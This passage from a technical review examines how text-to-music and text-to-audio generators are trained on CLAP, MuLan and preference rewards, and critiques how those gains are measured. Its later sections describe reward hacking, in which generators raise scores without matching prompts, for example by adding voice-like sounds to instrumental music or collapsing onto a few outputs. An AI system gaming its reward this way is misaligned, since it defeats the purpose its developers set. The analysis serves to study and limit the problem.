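| MusicRL-R | MuLan and quality | 0.71 | 4.4 | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | User preferences | 0.55 | 4.0 | 3.54 |

The MuLan score rose from 0.58 to 0.71 with or without the added quality reward, but in both cases the MuLan score was also used as a reward in training.

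In the listening test, raters heard clips from two models for the same prompt and gave each clip a single score that combined text match, acoustic quality and overall appeal, so the results don't show whether the music matched its prompts better. Raters preferred MusicRL-R to MusicLM in 65% of comparisons and MusicLM in 13%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, MusicRL-R's win rate was 83%. MusicRL-U won 74% against MusicLM. A fifth model, MusicRL-RU, made by briefly training MusicRL-R on user preferences, did best, with an average rating of 3.82 and a win rate of 87%.

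MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U got the same average rating, although their MuLan scores were 0.71 and 0.55. Perhaps raters noticed the better text match but preferred MusicRL-U's music in other ways, or perhaps the difference in MuLan score was hard to hear. A separate rating for text match would have helped distinguish these explanations, as would a listening test of the model trained only on MuLan.

The MuLan score barely predicted which clip users preferred. In 15,000 pairs kept for testing, users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score 51.6% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The quality estimate matched users' choices 53.3% of the time, and the model trained on user preferences matched them 60% of the time. Cideron and colleagues' team also agreed with users on only 60% of the 156 pairs they checked. These figures don't show how well the MuLan score measures text match, because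 users could choose the clip they liked better even if it fit the prompt less well. Many users seem to have done so, since the preference model was about as accurate when trained without the prompt.

### When the preference reward went too far

Training could overoptimize the preference reward in fewer than 2,000 steps, while optimizing the other two rewards took about 10,000. When training on user preferences continued too long, the MuLan score fell sharply.

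The MuLan score may have fallen because the generator stopped following its prompts. The preference reward would do little to prevent this. Since the prompt hardly affected the reward model's accuracy, the generator could probably raise the reward by moving towards the same popular sound whatever the prompt said. But the MuLan score only estimates how well the audio matches the text. It could also have fallen because the generator drifted towards sounds unlike the recordings MuLan was trained on, even if a listener still heard the requested genre. Cideron and colleagues report no listening test of the overtrained model, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

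The fall is still better evidence about text match than the earlier rise from 0.58 to 0.71. Training on the MuLan score favors clips that MuLan scores too high, so part of the rise may come from scoring errors, whereas training on user preferences has no similar tendency to favor clips that MuLan scores too low. A small fall may not matter much to listeners, though, since raters clearly preferred MusicRL-U to MusicLM even though its score had dropped from 0.58 to 0.55.

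### DRAGON and its 20 rewards

Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, trained the same diffusion generator of instrumental music separately on each of 20 rewards. At each training step, the generator makes two clips for every prompt in a batch. If the reward scores single clips, training moves the generator towards the better-scoring clip in each pair and away from the other.

To measure the effect, they generated one clip for each of 2,185 prompts before and after training, from the same starting noise. The *win rate* is the share of prompts for which the clip from the trained model scored higher. Four of the rewards show how training on one measure affected the others:

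| Reward used in training | Win rate on that reward | Win rate on CLAP score | Win rate on predicted aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | 60.1% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| Predicted aesthetics | 85.2% | 52.2% | 85.2% |
| Closeness to real music | 93.9% | 50.9% | 78.3% |
| Closeness to captions in general | 83.5% | 65.4% | 78.3% |

Training on the CLAP score raised it only from 0.300 to 0.317. The win rate of 60.1% is also well below the 81% average that the 20 rewards achieved on their own measures. As with MusicRL, the same score served as both the reward and the evaluation measure.

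For the reward in the last row of the table, Bai and colleagues cut a clip into short pieces, computed their CLAP vectors and compared the mean and spread of these vectors with those of the text vectors for a whole collection of captions. This reward doesn't use the clip's own prompt, yet training on it raised the clip's CLAP score with that prompt more often than training on the CLAP score did.

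A CLAP score can rise for reasons unrelated to the particular prompt. Suppose a prompt's text vector is m + u, where m is the average over all captions and u is what distinguishes this prompt from the rest. If a clip's vector moves towards m, its score will rise with nearly every prompt, including the wrong ones. Cleaner audio might have a similar effect. One way to check would be to score each clip against other prompts as well and see whether its score with the right prompt has risen more than its scores with the others. Bai and colleagues compare each clip only with its own prompt.

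The 68.7% win rate on predicted aesthetics may not mean that CLAP training also makes music more pleasant, because the aesthetics predictor works from CLAP's audio vectors and the two measures may share errors. In the human ratings used to train that predictor, the correlation between CLAP score and aesthetics was only 0.194 overall and 0.135 among clips for the same prompt.

Bai and colleagues' listening test compared the original generator with the models trained on predicted aesthetics and on closeness to real music, but not with the CLAP-trained model. The 21 raters heard five-second excerpts and judged only overall quality. They preferred the trained models in 60.2% and 61.0% of comparisons, while the aesthetics predictor had given the two models win rates of 85.2% and 78.3%. The test shows that some rewards improved the sound, but it didn't measure text match, and five seconds is too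 short to judge structure.

### The June 2026 system

The competition entry described in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* used CLAP at almost every stage. Its generator makes ten-second instrumental clips and receives CLAP's text features as part of its input. TuneJury, the preference reward, also works from CLAP vectors, together with those of a second audio model. The developers measured each stage on 100 prompts:

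| Stage | CLAP score | TuneJury reward |
|---|---|---|
| Released baseline model | 0.230 | −0.392 |
| New model, trained with each recording's TuneJury score as an extra input | 0.262 | +0.028 |
| Further training that included the best tenth of its own clips | 0.290 | +0.524 |
| Different way of feeding in the TuneJury score | 0.283 | +0.535 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by CLAP | 0.285 | +0.533 |
| Same final model, different random seed | 0.300 | +0.550 |

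The largest gain between the developers' successive models, from 0.262 to 0.290, was statistically significant. The developers chose the best tenth by weighting the TuneJury reward and the CLAP score equally, so CLAP was half of the selection criterion and also the measure of improvement. The DPO stage used CLAP alone to pick the better and worse clips, but it raised the score by only 0.002. This was within the noise, since changing the random seed made a difference of 0.015. The 100 prompts are therefore too few to show small gains.

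TuneJury is a weak guide to text match. Kim and colleagues report that its Spearman correlation with PAM's music ratings is 0.610 for musicality but only 0.253 for text match. The text-match correlation is lower than that of either CLAP checkpoint in Ma and colleagues' table. Most of TuneJury's training labels record a general preference, and some come from people who never saw the prompt.

The reward also led to an obvious failure. At first, the developers used TuneJury scores for full recordings, including those with singing. The generator learned to add voice-like sounds, which raised the reward even though the task was to generate instrumental music. When they scored the recordings with the vocals removed, the generator's output moved much closer to a reference set of instrumental music. Some voice-like sounds remained, so the developers also ran every finished clip through a vocal remover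 three times.

The paper reports no listening test. The competition organizers used an audio-language judge, which had no part in the training, to estimate how many of the requested concepts a piece contains. The final system scored 0.763, but the paper gives no such score for the baseline or the earlier stages, so readers cannot tell whether training improved the score.

### Yardsticks that share an encoder with the reward

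An evaluation score that differs from the reward may still not be an independent check on it. Ma and colleagues used CMI-RM to choose the best of ten clips from the generator MusicGen and reported that the average MuQ-MuLan score rose from 0.298 to 0.339. But CMI-RM is built on MuQ-MuLan's encoders, so both may overrate the same clips. In the team's listening tests, people didn't consistently prefer clips chosen from more candidates.

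Kim and colleagues' experiments with TuneJury have the same weakness. They kept the generators fixed and adjusted each clip's starting noise to raise its TuneJury reward. The reward rose for both generators, but the CLAP score rose from 0.150 to 0.193 for TangoFlux and fell from 0.196 to 0.189 for a small version of Stable Audio Open. TangoFlux started with a much lower reward, so it may have had more obvious faults to fix. The fall for Stable Audio Open is small and comes from only 30 prompts. The rise for TangoFlux comes from 100 prompts, but TuneJury uses CLAP's vectors, so listeners or a scorer with a different encoder would need to confirm the improvement.

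## Training sound generators on CLAP similarity

Li and colleagues note that CLAP was the usual reward for generators of everyday sounds until 2026, and they replace it with an audio-language judge. Developers have mainly used CLAP scores to select training pairs from a fixed collection of clips, to rank new clips from the generator over several rounds, and to reinforce high-scoring clips directly with GRPO.

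### Tango 2 and the Audio-Alpaca pairs

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) trained a sound generator on preference pairs, which they believe was the first attempt to do so. They used the diffusion generator Tango to make every clip in their set of pairs, Audio-Alpaca. To get varied prompts, they grouped the AudioCaps training captions into 200 clusters by meaning and took 70 from each.

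For some pairs, Tango generated four clips from the same prompt. The clip with the highest CLAP score was paired, as the better clip, with each of the other three. In one version, Tango used between 5 and 100 denoising steps for the four clips, so some were rougher than others.

For the remaining pairs, Majumder and colleagues had GPT-4 alter the prompt. Tango's clip from the original prompt was the better one in each pair, and its clip from the altered prompt was the worse one. Some alterations changed the sounds, for example from race cars to bicycles. Others were meant to change the order of events in captions with words such as "before" or "then".

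GPT-4 did this unreliably. In the published example, a man speaks and then a sewing machine runs. Two of GPT-4's five versions put the machine first. Two others keep the order but replace the machine with a blender or the man with a woman. The fifth has the machine "heard after a man's voice", which is the original order in different words. A clip that followed this version would also match the original prompt, yet it would enter the pool as a worse clip.

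CLAP then decided which pairs to keep. Each pair had to meet three conditions on two LAION checkpoints:

| Condition | 630k-audioset-best | 630k-best |
|---|---|---|
| Better clip's score | At least 0.45 | At least 0.60 |
| Worse clip's score | At least 0.40 | At least 0 |
| Gap between them | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

The minimum for the better clip is meant to ensure a good match. The minimum for the worse clip and the upper limit on the gap exclude clips that have little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 pairs passed:

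| Source of the worse clip | Pairs | Average gap in CLAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different numbers of steps | 3,004 | 0.198 |
| Same prompt, same number of steps | 2,725 | 0.153 |
| Prompt with altered sounds | 4,544 | 0.216 |
| Prompt with altered timing | 4,752 | 0.191 |

The minimum gap partly defeats the purpose of the reversed prompts, which is to teach order without relying on a scorer to detect it. Two clips that differ only in order usually have similar CLAP scores, so the filter discards them. The pairs that remain probably differ in other ways too, such as a missing or replaced sound.

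Majumder and colleagues first trained Tango on the better clips as if they were ordinary captioned recordings, then ran DPO on the pairs. The resulting model, Tango 2, had a lower rate of ordering errors on a separate benchmark of timed prompts (87.0%, down from 88.2%). Without the altered-timing pairs, the rate was 88%, so these pairs may account for most of this small improvement.

The average CLAP score rose from 0.54 to 0.57. Leaving out both kinds of altered prompt removed the gain, while leaving out the same-prompt pairs still gave 0.56. The test without altered prompts had fewer pairs to train on (5,729 against 9,296), which may explain some of the difference. Still, ranking Tango's clips by CLAP score did little here without the altered prompts.

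Listeners' average relevance rating also rose, from 3.77 to 4.07 out of 5, in a test with 50 AudioCaps prompts and at least four raters per clip. Ratings rose more on prompts with one sound (0.61) than on prompts with several (0.27), whereas CLAP scores rose more on prompts with several (0.03) than on prompts with one (0.01). The averages imply that only about five of the 50 prompts had a single sound, so the larger gain in ratings on those prompts is not reliable. Still, although the CLAP scores suggest that Tango 2 improved most on complex prompts, the listening test gives no sign of this.

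*TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested Tango and Tango 2 on 1,500 new and existing prompts. Ordinary listeners rated how well the audio matched the text, with average scores of 5.94 out of 10 for Tango 2 and 5.81 for Tango. Experts gave them 7.59 and 6.81, respectively. This outside test supports a real gain in adherence, though the gain was small in ordinary listeners' ratings.

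### Repeated ranking in TangoFlux

Audio-Alpaca's clips become outdated as training changes the generator, so Hung and colleagues make new pairs throughout training. Their method, CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO), repeats these steps:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts at random from the AudioCaps training captions.
2. Generate five clips for each prompt with the current generator.
3. Score the clips with the 630k-audioset-best checkpoint.
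4. Pair the highest-scoring clip for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.
5. Train on the 20,000 pairs for eight epochs, then return to step 1 with the new generator.

The method sets no minimum score or score gap, so a prompt yields a pair even when all five clips are poor or nearly tied. The team ran five rounds, starting from a generator they had trained conventionally on WavCaps and AudioCaps.

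When Hung and colleagues trained on pairs made from newly generated clips in each round, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round. When they reused the first round's pairs, the score peaked in the second round and by the fifth was lower than after the first. Two measures that don't use CLAP had also worsened by then. They suggest that the decline with fixed pairs was overoptimization, though it was an unusual case because the CLAP score itself fell. DPO was still separating the old pairs, but this no longer raised the scores of the generator's new clips.

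Using more clips per prompt raised the CLAP score slightly. After one round of training, the score rose from 0.431 to 0.443 with two clips, 0.453 with five and 0.455 with ten. Hung and colleagues also tried GRPO's loss and got 0.448, but they used a fixed set of clips, so this was not a full test of GRPO.

### The change to the loss

DPO's loss depends only on d(better) − d(worse), where d is the change in the generator's prediction error on a clip since training began. If the error falls by 0.05 on the better clip and rises by 0.05 on the worse one, the difference is −0.10. If the error instead rises by 0.10 on the better clip and 0.20 on the worse one, the difference and the loss are the same, although the generator has become worse at reproducing both clips.

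To discourage this, Hung and colleagues add the ordinary flow-matching error on the better clip:

L_CRPO = L_DPO + L_FM(better clip)

An increase in that error now raises the loss directly. In a comparison on fixed pairs, the errors on both clips still grew each round, but more slowly than with DPO alone, where growth sped up after the third round. The new loss also gave higher CLAP scores, with little change in the other automatic measures.

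The added term has a drawback that the comparison doesn't measure. It trains the generator to reproduce the better clip, which was chosen only because it had the highest CLAP score of five. If that clip lacks a sound from the prompt, the generator trains directly on audio that doesn't match its text.

### When the top-scoring clip lacks a sound

The table lists six clips for the prompt "a dog barks, then a car drives off", with invented CLAP scores. The last column shows each clip's advantage under GRPO.

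| Clip | What it contains | CLAP score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loud, clear barking; no car | 0.56 | +1.25 |
| B | Dog, then car, both clear | 0.52 | +0.75 |
| C | Car, then dog | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| D | Dog, then a faint car | 0.47 | +0.12 |
| E | Car only | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| F | Dog, then car, both faint under hiss | 0.33 | −1.62 |

Clip A could score highest because loud barking fills most of it and dominates the audio vector. As *T2A-Feedback* points out, a single score for a whole sentence cannot show which of the sounds it describes are missing.

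CRPO pairs A with F. A has louder barking than F, no hiss and no car, and training pushes the generator towards all three differences. The first two are improvements, but the third removes a sound specified in the prompt. Clip B, which a listener would choose, has no effect. The extra term in the loss adds to the problem by training the generator to reproduce A for a prompt that mentions a car.

Audio-Alpaca's thresholds wouldn't help. Under those for the 630k-audioset-best checkpoint, A and B score too close together to form a pair, and E and F score too low to serve as the worse clip. The remaining pairs are A with C and A with D. In both, the preferred clip is A, which has no car, and the rejected clip has one. A second checkpoint would block these pairs only if it scored the clips differently.

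GRPO uses all six clips. It reinforces A most strongly, but it also reinforces B, which has both sounds in the right order, and C, which has them in the wrong order. It discourages F more than E, which has no dog.

None of the three studies counts how often the preferred clip lacks a requested sound. But in Kuan and colleagues' tests, the checkpoint that CRPO uses ranked only 64.6% of BATON's two-sound pairs correctly. CRPO may do better because it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of five clips, but a sizeable minority of its pairs will probably still favor the wrong clip.

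### What listeners heard in TangoFlux

The best evidence that CLAP ranking improves adherence to the prompt is a listening test in which Hung and colleagues compared five versions of the same generator on 50 AudioCaps test prompts. They calculated Elo scores from pairwise comparisons of the listeners' ratings.

| Further training | CLAP score | Relevance (Elo) | Quality (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 1,253 | 1,325 |
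| BATON's human labels, one round | 0.437 | 1,392 | 1,253 |
| Audio-Alpaca, one round | 0.448 | 1,366 | 1,428 |
| CRPO, one round | 0.453 | 1,467 | 1,446 |
| CRPO, five rounds | 0.480 | 1,520 | 1,546 |

Five rounds of CRPO raised the model's Elo score for relevance by 267 points. Under the standard Elo formula, the trained version would win about 82% of relevance comparisons with the original. Both versions have the same design and initial training, so the preference training probably caused the improvement.

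The first round brought 214 of the 267 points gained in relevance but less than half of the rise in CLAP score. Over the next four rounds, the CLAP score rose by another 0.027 and relevance by 53 points, enough for the later version to win about 58% of comparisons with the first-round version. With only 50 prompts, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a given rise in CLAP score came with a smaller gain in relevance for listeners as training went on.

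Training on BATON's human labels raised relevance, as judged by listeners, about as much as training on Audio-Alpaca's pairs, even though it raised the CLAP score much less. (BATON is slightly ahead by Elo, and Audio-Alpaca by average standardized rating.) The human labels apparently improved relevance in ways that listeners noticed but the CLAP score mostly didn't reflect. Training on them also lowered the generator's quality rating.

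CRPO's clips came from TangoFlux, the generator being trained, while the clips in BATON and Audio-Alpaca came from Tango. CRPO's lead over those two sets therefore doesn't show that CLAP ranks clips better than people do. A fairer comparison would have people label TangoFlux's own clips.

Hung and colleagues' comparison of four generators used 50 harder prompts, with three to six events each. TangoFlux scored 1,628 for relevance, ahead of Tango 2 at 1,507. The two also differ in design and training data, so this lead can't be credited to CRPO.

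### GRPO with CLAP and two other rewards

A generator can also learn from the CLAP score without ranking clips. *Accelerating Diffusion-Based Text-to-Audio Generation with Consistency Distillation* (2023) relies on CLAP being a neural network, which lets training calculate how each small change in the audio would change the score and adjust the generator to raise it. This is practical only for a generator that makes a clip in a single step, because the hundreds of steps in an ordinary diffusion model would require too much computation.

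GRPO needs only the finished clips and their scores. Gu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, applied it to TangoFlux in March 2026. They tested CLAP along with two rewards that compare generated audio with real recordings:

- *KL divergence* compares the sounds that an automatic tagger detects in a generated clip with those it detects in the original recording for the same caption.
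- *Fréchet distance* compares the average and spread of audio features in a set of generated clips with those in a set of recordings.

Lower is better for both. Unlike CLAP, the KL reward needs a matching recording for every prompt.

Before using any reward, the team trained TangoFlux on Microsoft's internal recordings, using both the original captions and richer ones generated by language models. All the GRPO runs started from this trained model.

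| Version | Fréchet distance | KL divergence | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 181.5 | 2.142 | 0.326 |
| With richer captions | 161.9 | 1.028 | 0.546 |
| Then GRPO on CLAP | 171.8 | 1.060 | 0.565 |
| Then GRPO on KL | 167.5 | 1.021 | 0.559 |
| Then GRPO on Fréchet distance | 157.7 | 1.090 | 0.553 |
| Then GRPO on all three | 158.8 | 1.012 | 0.567 |

The CLAP score rose by 0.241 in total, and 0.220 of that came before GRPO. Gu and colleagues report no version trained on the same recordings with only the original captions, so some of the 0.220 may come from the recordings rather than the captions. For developers with poor captions, the lesson is still to improve the training data before turning to rewards.

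GRPO on CLAP alone raised the CLAP score by 0.020, less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.03 on each figure. The KL reward raised it by 0.013 without using CLAP. The clearest effect of the CLAP reward was to worsen the KL divergence from 1.028 to 1.060, and the uncertainty ranges for those two figures don't overlap. As measured by the tagger, the clips had moved further from the sounds in the original recordings.

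This doesn't prove that adherence got worse, because a clip can match its caption and still differ from its one reference recording. The recording might include a passing voice, for example, that the caption leaves out. But a generator that had learned to include more of the requested sounds should normally have moved closer to the recordings.

Combining the three rewards avoided the trade-off, giving the best KL and CLAP figures in the table and nearly the best Fréchet distance. Gu and colleagues describe the combination as weighted, but their formula adds the rewards without weights. They also don't explain how a Fréchet distance, which describes a whole set of clips, becomes a reward for a single clip. Without these details, it is hard to tell how much each reward contributed. They ran no listening test, so it is unknown whether anyone would hear the difference GRPO made.

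### Using CLAP to evaluate CLAP training

All three projects report a higher CLAP score as evidence that their outputs follow the prompt more closely. Hung and colleagues take the most care to separate training from evaluation, using the 630k-audioset-best checkpoint for the first and 630k-audioset-fusion-best for the second. Gu and colleagues don't name the checkpoint they use for either.

Evaluating with a different checkpoint offers limited protection. In one experiment, Hung and colleagues left TangoFlux unchanged, generated 15 clips for each prompt and used the first checkpoint to choose the best. The average score from the second checkpoint rose from 0.480 to 0.502. The two checkpoints' scores are therefore somewhat correlated, and they may share some errors. KL divergence, which doesn't depend on CLAP, fell from 1.15 to 1.11, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

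The two measures disagree more about prompts with several sounds. In an earlier version of their paper, Hung and colleagues give separate results for these prompts:

| Test prompts | CLAP score, before and after CRPO | KL divergence, before and after CRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.431 → 0.480 | 1.22 → 1.15 |
| Several events only | 0.438 → 0.488 | 1.23 → 1.20 |

On prompts with several events, the generator's CLAP score improved as much as it did on the whole set, but its KL divergence improved less than half as much. This would be expected if some clips got higher CLAP scores because one sound became clearer while another was still missing. Hung and colleagues instead take TangoFlux's high CLAP scores on these prompts as a sign that it handles complex instructions well.

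Human counts of the sounds in each clip would help settle the question. *Auffusion* (2024), which describes another diffusion generator, includes such a test. Raters counted how many events in each clip matched the text, using 20 captions with one event, 20 with two, and 20 with three or more. The CLAP score didn't accurately reflect these judgments, particularly for prompts with several events. No one has published the same counts for a generator before and after CLAP training.

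TTA-Bench shows that how well CLAP scores match human ratings also depends on who the listeners are. Across the ten generators that Wang and colleagues tested, the average CLAP score has a correlation of 0.88 with ordinary listeners' average ratings of text match but only 0.33 with experts' ratings. AudioLDM has a higher CLAP score than AudioLDM 2 (0.44 to 0.40), and ordinary listeners also rated it higher (5.52 to 5.06), but experts rated it far lower (4.51 to 7.51). Ten generators are too few for precise correlations, but the experts' three-point gap is large on a ten-point scale.

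The listening tests of Tango 2 and TangoFlux are therefore much stronger evidence than their CLAP scores, but they do not show whether the generators got better at putting sounds in the right order. Hung and colleagues told listeners to give a single relevance rating based on whether the requested sounds were present and in the right order, so the generators could have earned their higher ratings just by including more of the sounds. The only separate measure of order in these studies is Tango 2's ordering error rate, which fell by 1.2 percentage points.

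## Raising the score without matching the prompt

Training pushes a generator towards high-scoring clips, whether they score high because they match the prompt or because the scorer makes a mistake. *Overoptimization*, also called reward hacking, means continuing to raise a reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Typically, the reward and the actual match to the prompt rise together at first, then the match levels off and falls while the reward keeps rising.

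If a scorer's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to how well clips match their prompts, picking higher-scoring clips still improves the match on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Such errors therefore don't explain the fall in match, which requires some clips to score very high despite matching badly.

Suppose listeners' ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the scorer gives 999 of every 1,000 clips the same rating listeners would. It gives the remaining clip an 11, although listeners would give it a 1. The table shows what happens when a developer picks the top-scoring clip from groups of different sizes.

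| Clips to choose from | Average score of the chosen clip | Average listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 24 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

This scorer would look nearly perfect in a test with 5 or 24 clips. Training could still exploit the flaw, because it uses far more clips and each update makes clips like the top-scoring ones more common. One round of TangoFlux's training, with 100,000 clips, would include about 100 faulty clips.

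Experiments on images show the same curve. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits a picture by training a small network to raise a chosen reward, such as ImageReward, which predicts people's preferences. The strongest reward setting raised ImageReward little more than moderate settings did, while the scores from three scorers not used in the editing got worse as optimization continued. The test covered only three pictures, with one run per setting.

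In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on four prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. On one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the score from a separate predictor of visual appeal began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. Both teams detected the fall with automatic scorers rather than people.

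A generator can raise its score without matching the prompt better by making outputs that the encoder represents incorrectly, by exploiting a fault that the scorer doesn't detect, or by collapsing to a few outputs that always score well. The evidence for all three is clearest in image generation.

### Pictures that the encoder misreads

CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP, scores a picture against a text by the same method, the cosine between their vectors. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) made tiny changes to a picture in the direction that raised its CLIP score with a given text. The changed picture looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

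They then allowed only images that an existing generator could produce, which is closer to reward training. Starting from a generated image of a dog, they adjusted the generator's input to raise the CLIP score with "A photo of a cat". The score went up and the colors shifted slightly, but the image still showed a dog.

Their remedy is to score many randomly altered copies of a picture and average the results:

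s_Aug(text, image) = average of s_CLIP(text, altered copy of the image)

The alterations change the colors, move or resize the picture, or cut out a patch. A change that exploits one exact arrangement of pixels rarely raises the score on most of the copies. When Liu, Gong and colleagues raised the average score across the copies instead, the dog became a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both experiments, so it didn't show which one had worked.

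For sound, a developer could shift a clip in time, change its volume or filter it slightly. Scoring ten copies would take about ten times the computation. This wouldn't help with a missing car sound, since every copy would lack it.

Zhou and colleagues report a larger change in score. They tried to add sunglasses to a face by optimizing the picture for CLIPScore, which rose from 0.223 to 0.356 without any sunglasses appearing. Under another objective, the sunglasses appeared but the score reached only 0.271. This is a single picture, but choosing between the two results by CLIPScore would favor the wrong one by a wide margin.

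The objective that worked adds noise to the edited picture and uses the image generator's own predictions to estimate

log p(noisy picture | requested description) − log p(noisy picture | original description)

It therefore rewards what distinguishes the request from the original, rather than general similarity to the request.

Both teams used the scorer's gradient, which shows how each small change to the picture affects the score. DPO and GRPO use only finished clips and their scores, so they are probably much less likely to find such precise changes. The one-step sound generator described earlier trains on CLAP's gradient, so it is probably more exposed to this problem.

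### Faults that the scorer doesn't register

Black and colleagues had a vision-language model, LLaVA, describe each picture from an image generator, and they rewarded the generator for how fully the description covered the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

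This training used only scores, not gradients, so it is closer to DPO and GRPO than the experiments with CLIP are. The nearest equivalent in sound might be a voice speaking the words of the prompt. An audio-language model that understands speech could treat those words as evidence for the sounds they name, but this is speculation based on the image result.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, measured where image scorers disagree with people. They generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts and had three annotators judge every image. CLIP's AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.717 on prompts that combined two objects and 0.595 on prompts that specified a number.

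One study shows a pair of pictures for "a book and a teddy bear" in which CLIP and three other scorers all gave the higher score to the one annotators had rejected. Two of those scorers had learned from large sets of human preferences. In the same study, generators trained on such scorers sometimes left out an object, added one the prompt didn't mention, or drew the wrong number of objects.

The equivalent in sound is the clip with loud barking and no car, where one dominant event raises the score even though the rest of the prompt is missing. CLAP is also weak on order, negation and counting, so a generator can get these wrong with little or no loss of reward.

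### Collapse onto a few outputs

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that a generator with no other constraint maximizes its average reward by always producing the same output. For one prompt, the average is

Σ p(x) R(x)

where p(x) is the probability of output x. This sum cannot exceed the highest reward of any single output, and it reaches that level only if all the probability is on the top scorer. (If several outputs tie for the top, the generator can divide the probability among them.)

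The proof also applies to a perfect scorer. A generator trained with one could end up producing a single excellent recording of "steady rain", which would reduce variety but not adherence. With a flawed scorer, collapse also removes the chance of getting a better clip on another attempt, because if the top-scoring clip lacks a car that the prompt asked for, every clip will lack it.

Real training stops well short of this limit, but it still visibly reduces variety. Jena and colleagues show six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, made by a generator trained on a preference score. The pictures score highly, but their poses and backgrounds vary much less than those in the original generator's pictures.

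Black and colleagues saw a milder narrowing when they trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures followed the prompts much better, but nearly all became more like cartoons or other artwork. This may be because the original training data shows animals doing human activities mostly in drawings, or because LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. A sound generator could similarly drift towards isolated, exaggerated barks if its scorer recognized them more reliably.

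### What researchers have found in sound

*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) found that public CLAP encoders misread some deliberately altered everyday sounds, and that the errors can carry over to audio-language models with CLAP-type encoders. This was an attack study that did not train a generator, so it does not show that a generator would learn to make such sounds.

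It is hard to find a clear published case of a generator learning to drop a requested sound because CLAP rewarded the omission. The closest is the GRPO experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which training on CLAP alone moved the clips further from the reference recordings. That result doesn't show that the clips followed their prompts less closely. Training on Fréchet distance alone also worsened KL divergence, so the problem wasn't specific to CLAP.

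There are clearer cases in music, though their rewards don't measure how well the audio matches a text prompt. The competition system described earlier learned to add voice-like sounds to instrumental music because they raised its preference reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a model that plays music live with a person. Its reward is the sum of a coherence score, a realism score and penalties for breaking set rules. Doubling the weight on coherence made little difference, but removing the rule penalties led to clear reward hacking.

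In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) discuss "verifier hacking" in sound, the harm from relying too heavily on one reward. They leave the generator unchanged, have it make several clips for each of 944 AudioCaps captions, and use a reward to pick the best clip. One reward is the CLAP score, and another predicts production quality on a scale from 0 to 10.

As a separate check, the audio-language model Audio Flamingo 3 gives the probability of "yes" when asked whether the clip contains what the prompt describes. (Jung and colleagues call this AQAScore, but their question is worded differently from the one in Kuan and colleagues' measure of the same name.)

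| How they chose the clip | CLAP score | Probability of "yes" | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.65 | 90.05% | 5.73 |
| Highest CLAP score | 0.72 | 91.57% | 5.81 |
| Highest production quality | 0.67 | 89.49% | 6.32 |
| Both rewards, standardized | 0.71 | 91.43% | 6.21 |

Jung and colleagues' evidence for verifier hacking is weak. It comes from the result for the production-quality reward, where the CLAP score rose but the probability of "yes" fell. The fall of 0.56 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, and the rise in CLAP score is smaller than its standard deviation. That reward also measures quality rather than adherence to the prompt. Choosing by CLAP score raised the probability of "yes", so the experiment provides no evidence that doing so harmed the match with the prompt.

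That doesn't rule out harm under stronger optimization. Jung and colleagues show that the CLAP and quality scores keep rising with more clips to choose from, but they don't show how the probability of "yes" changes, and overoptimization of the CLAP score might show up there.

| Way of raising the score | Evidence in images | Evidence in sound |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that the encoder misreads | Almost unchanged pictures with higher CLIP scores | Altered sounds that CLAP misreads, but no clear case of training producing them |
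| Faults that the scorer doesn't register | Written numbers in place of the right number of animals | Known weaknesses in CLAP, and voice-like sounds under a music preference reward |
| Collapse onto a few outputs | Loss of varied poses and backgrounds | Mainly inferred from images and from the mathematics |

### Limiting how far training goes

A common countermeasure subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then maximizes

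average reward − λ · KL(trained generator ‖ original generator)

The KL divergence here compares the two generators' output probabilities, unlike the KL measure that compares detected sounds. Jena and colleagues cannot compute it exactly for a diffusion model, so they penalize the squared difference between the two models' predictions at each denoising step. In the ideal case, the trained generator's probabilities are

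p_trained(x) ∝ p_original(x) · exp(R(x)/λ)

Suppose that, for the dog-and-car prompt, 30% of the original generator's clips contain both sounds and score 0.52, 10% contain only a loud dog and score 0.56, and the other 60% score 0.40. The formula gives these results:

| Penalty weight λ | Both sounds | Only a loud dog | Other clips | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.452 |
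| 0.2 | 40% | 16% | 44% | 0.474 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 39% | 9% | 0.524 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.558 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.560 |

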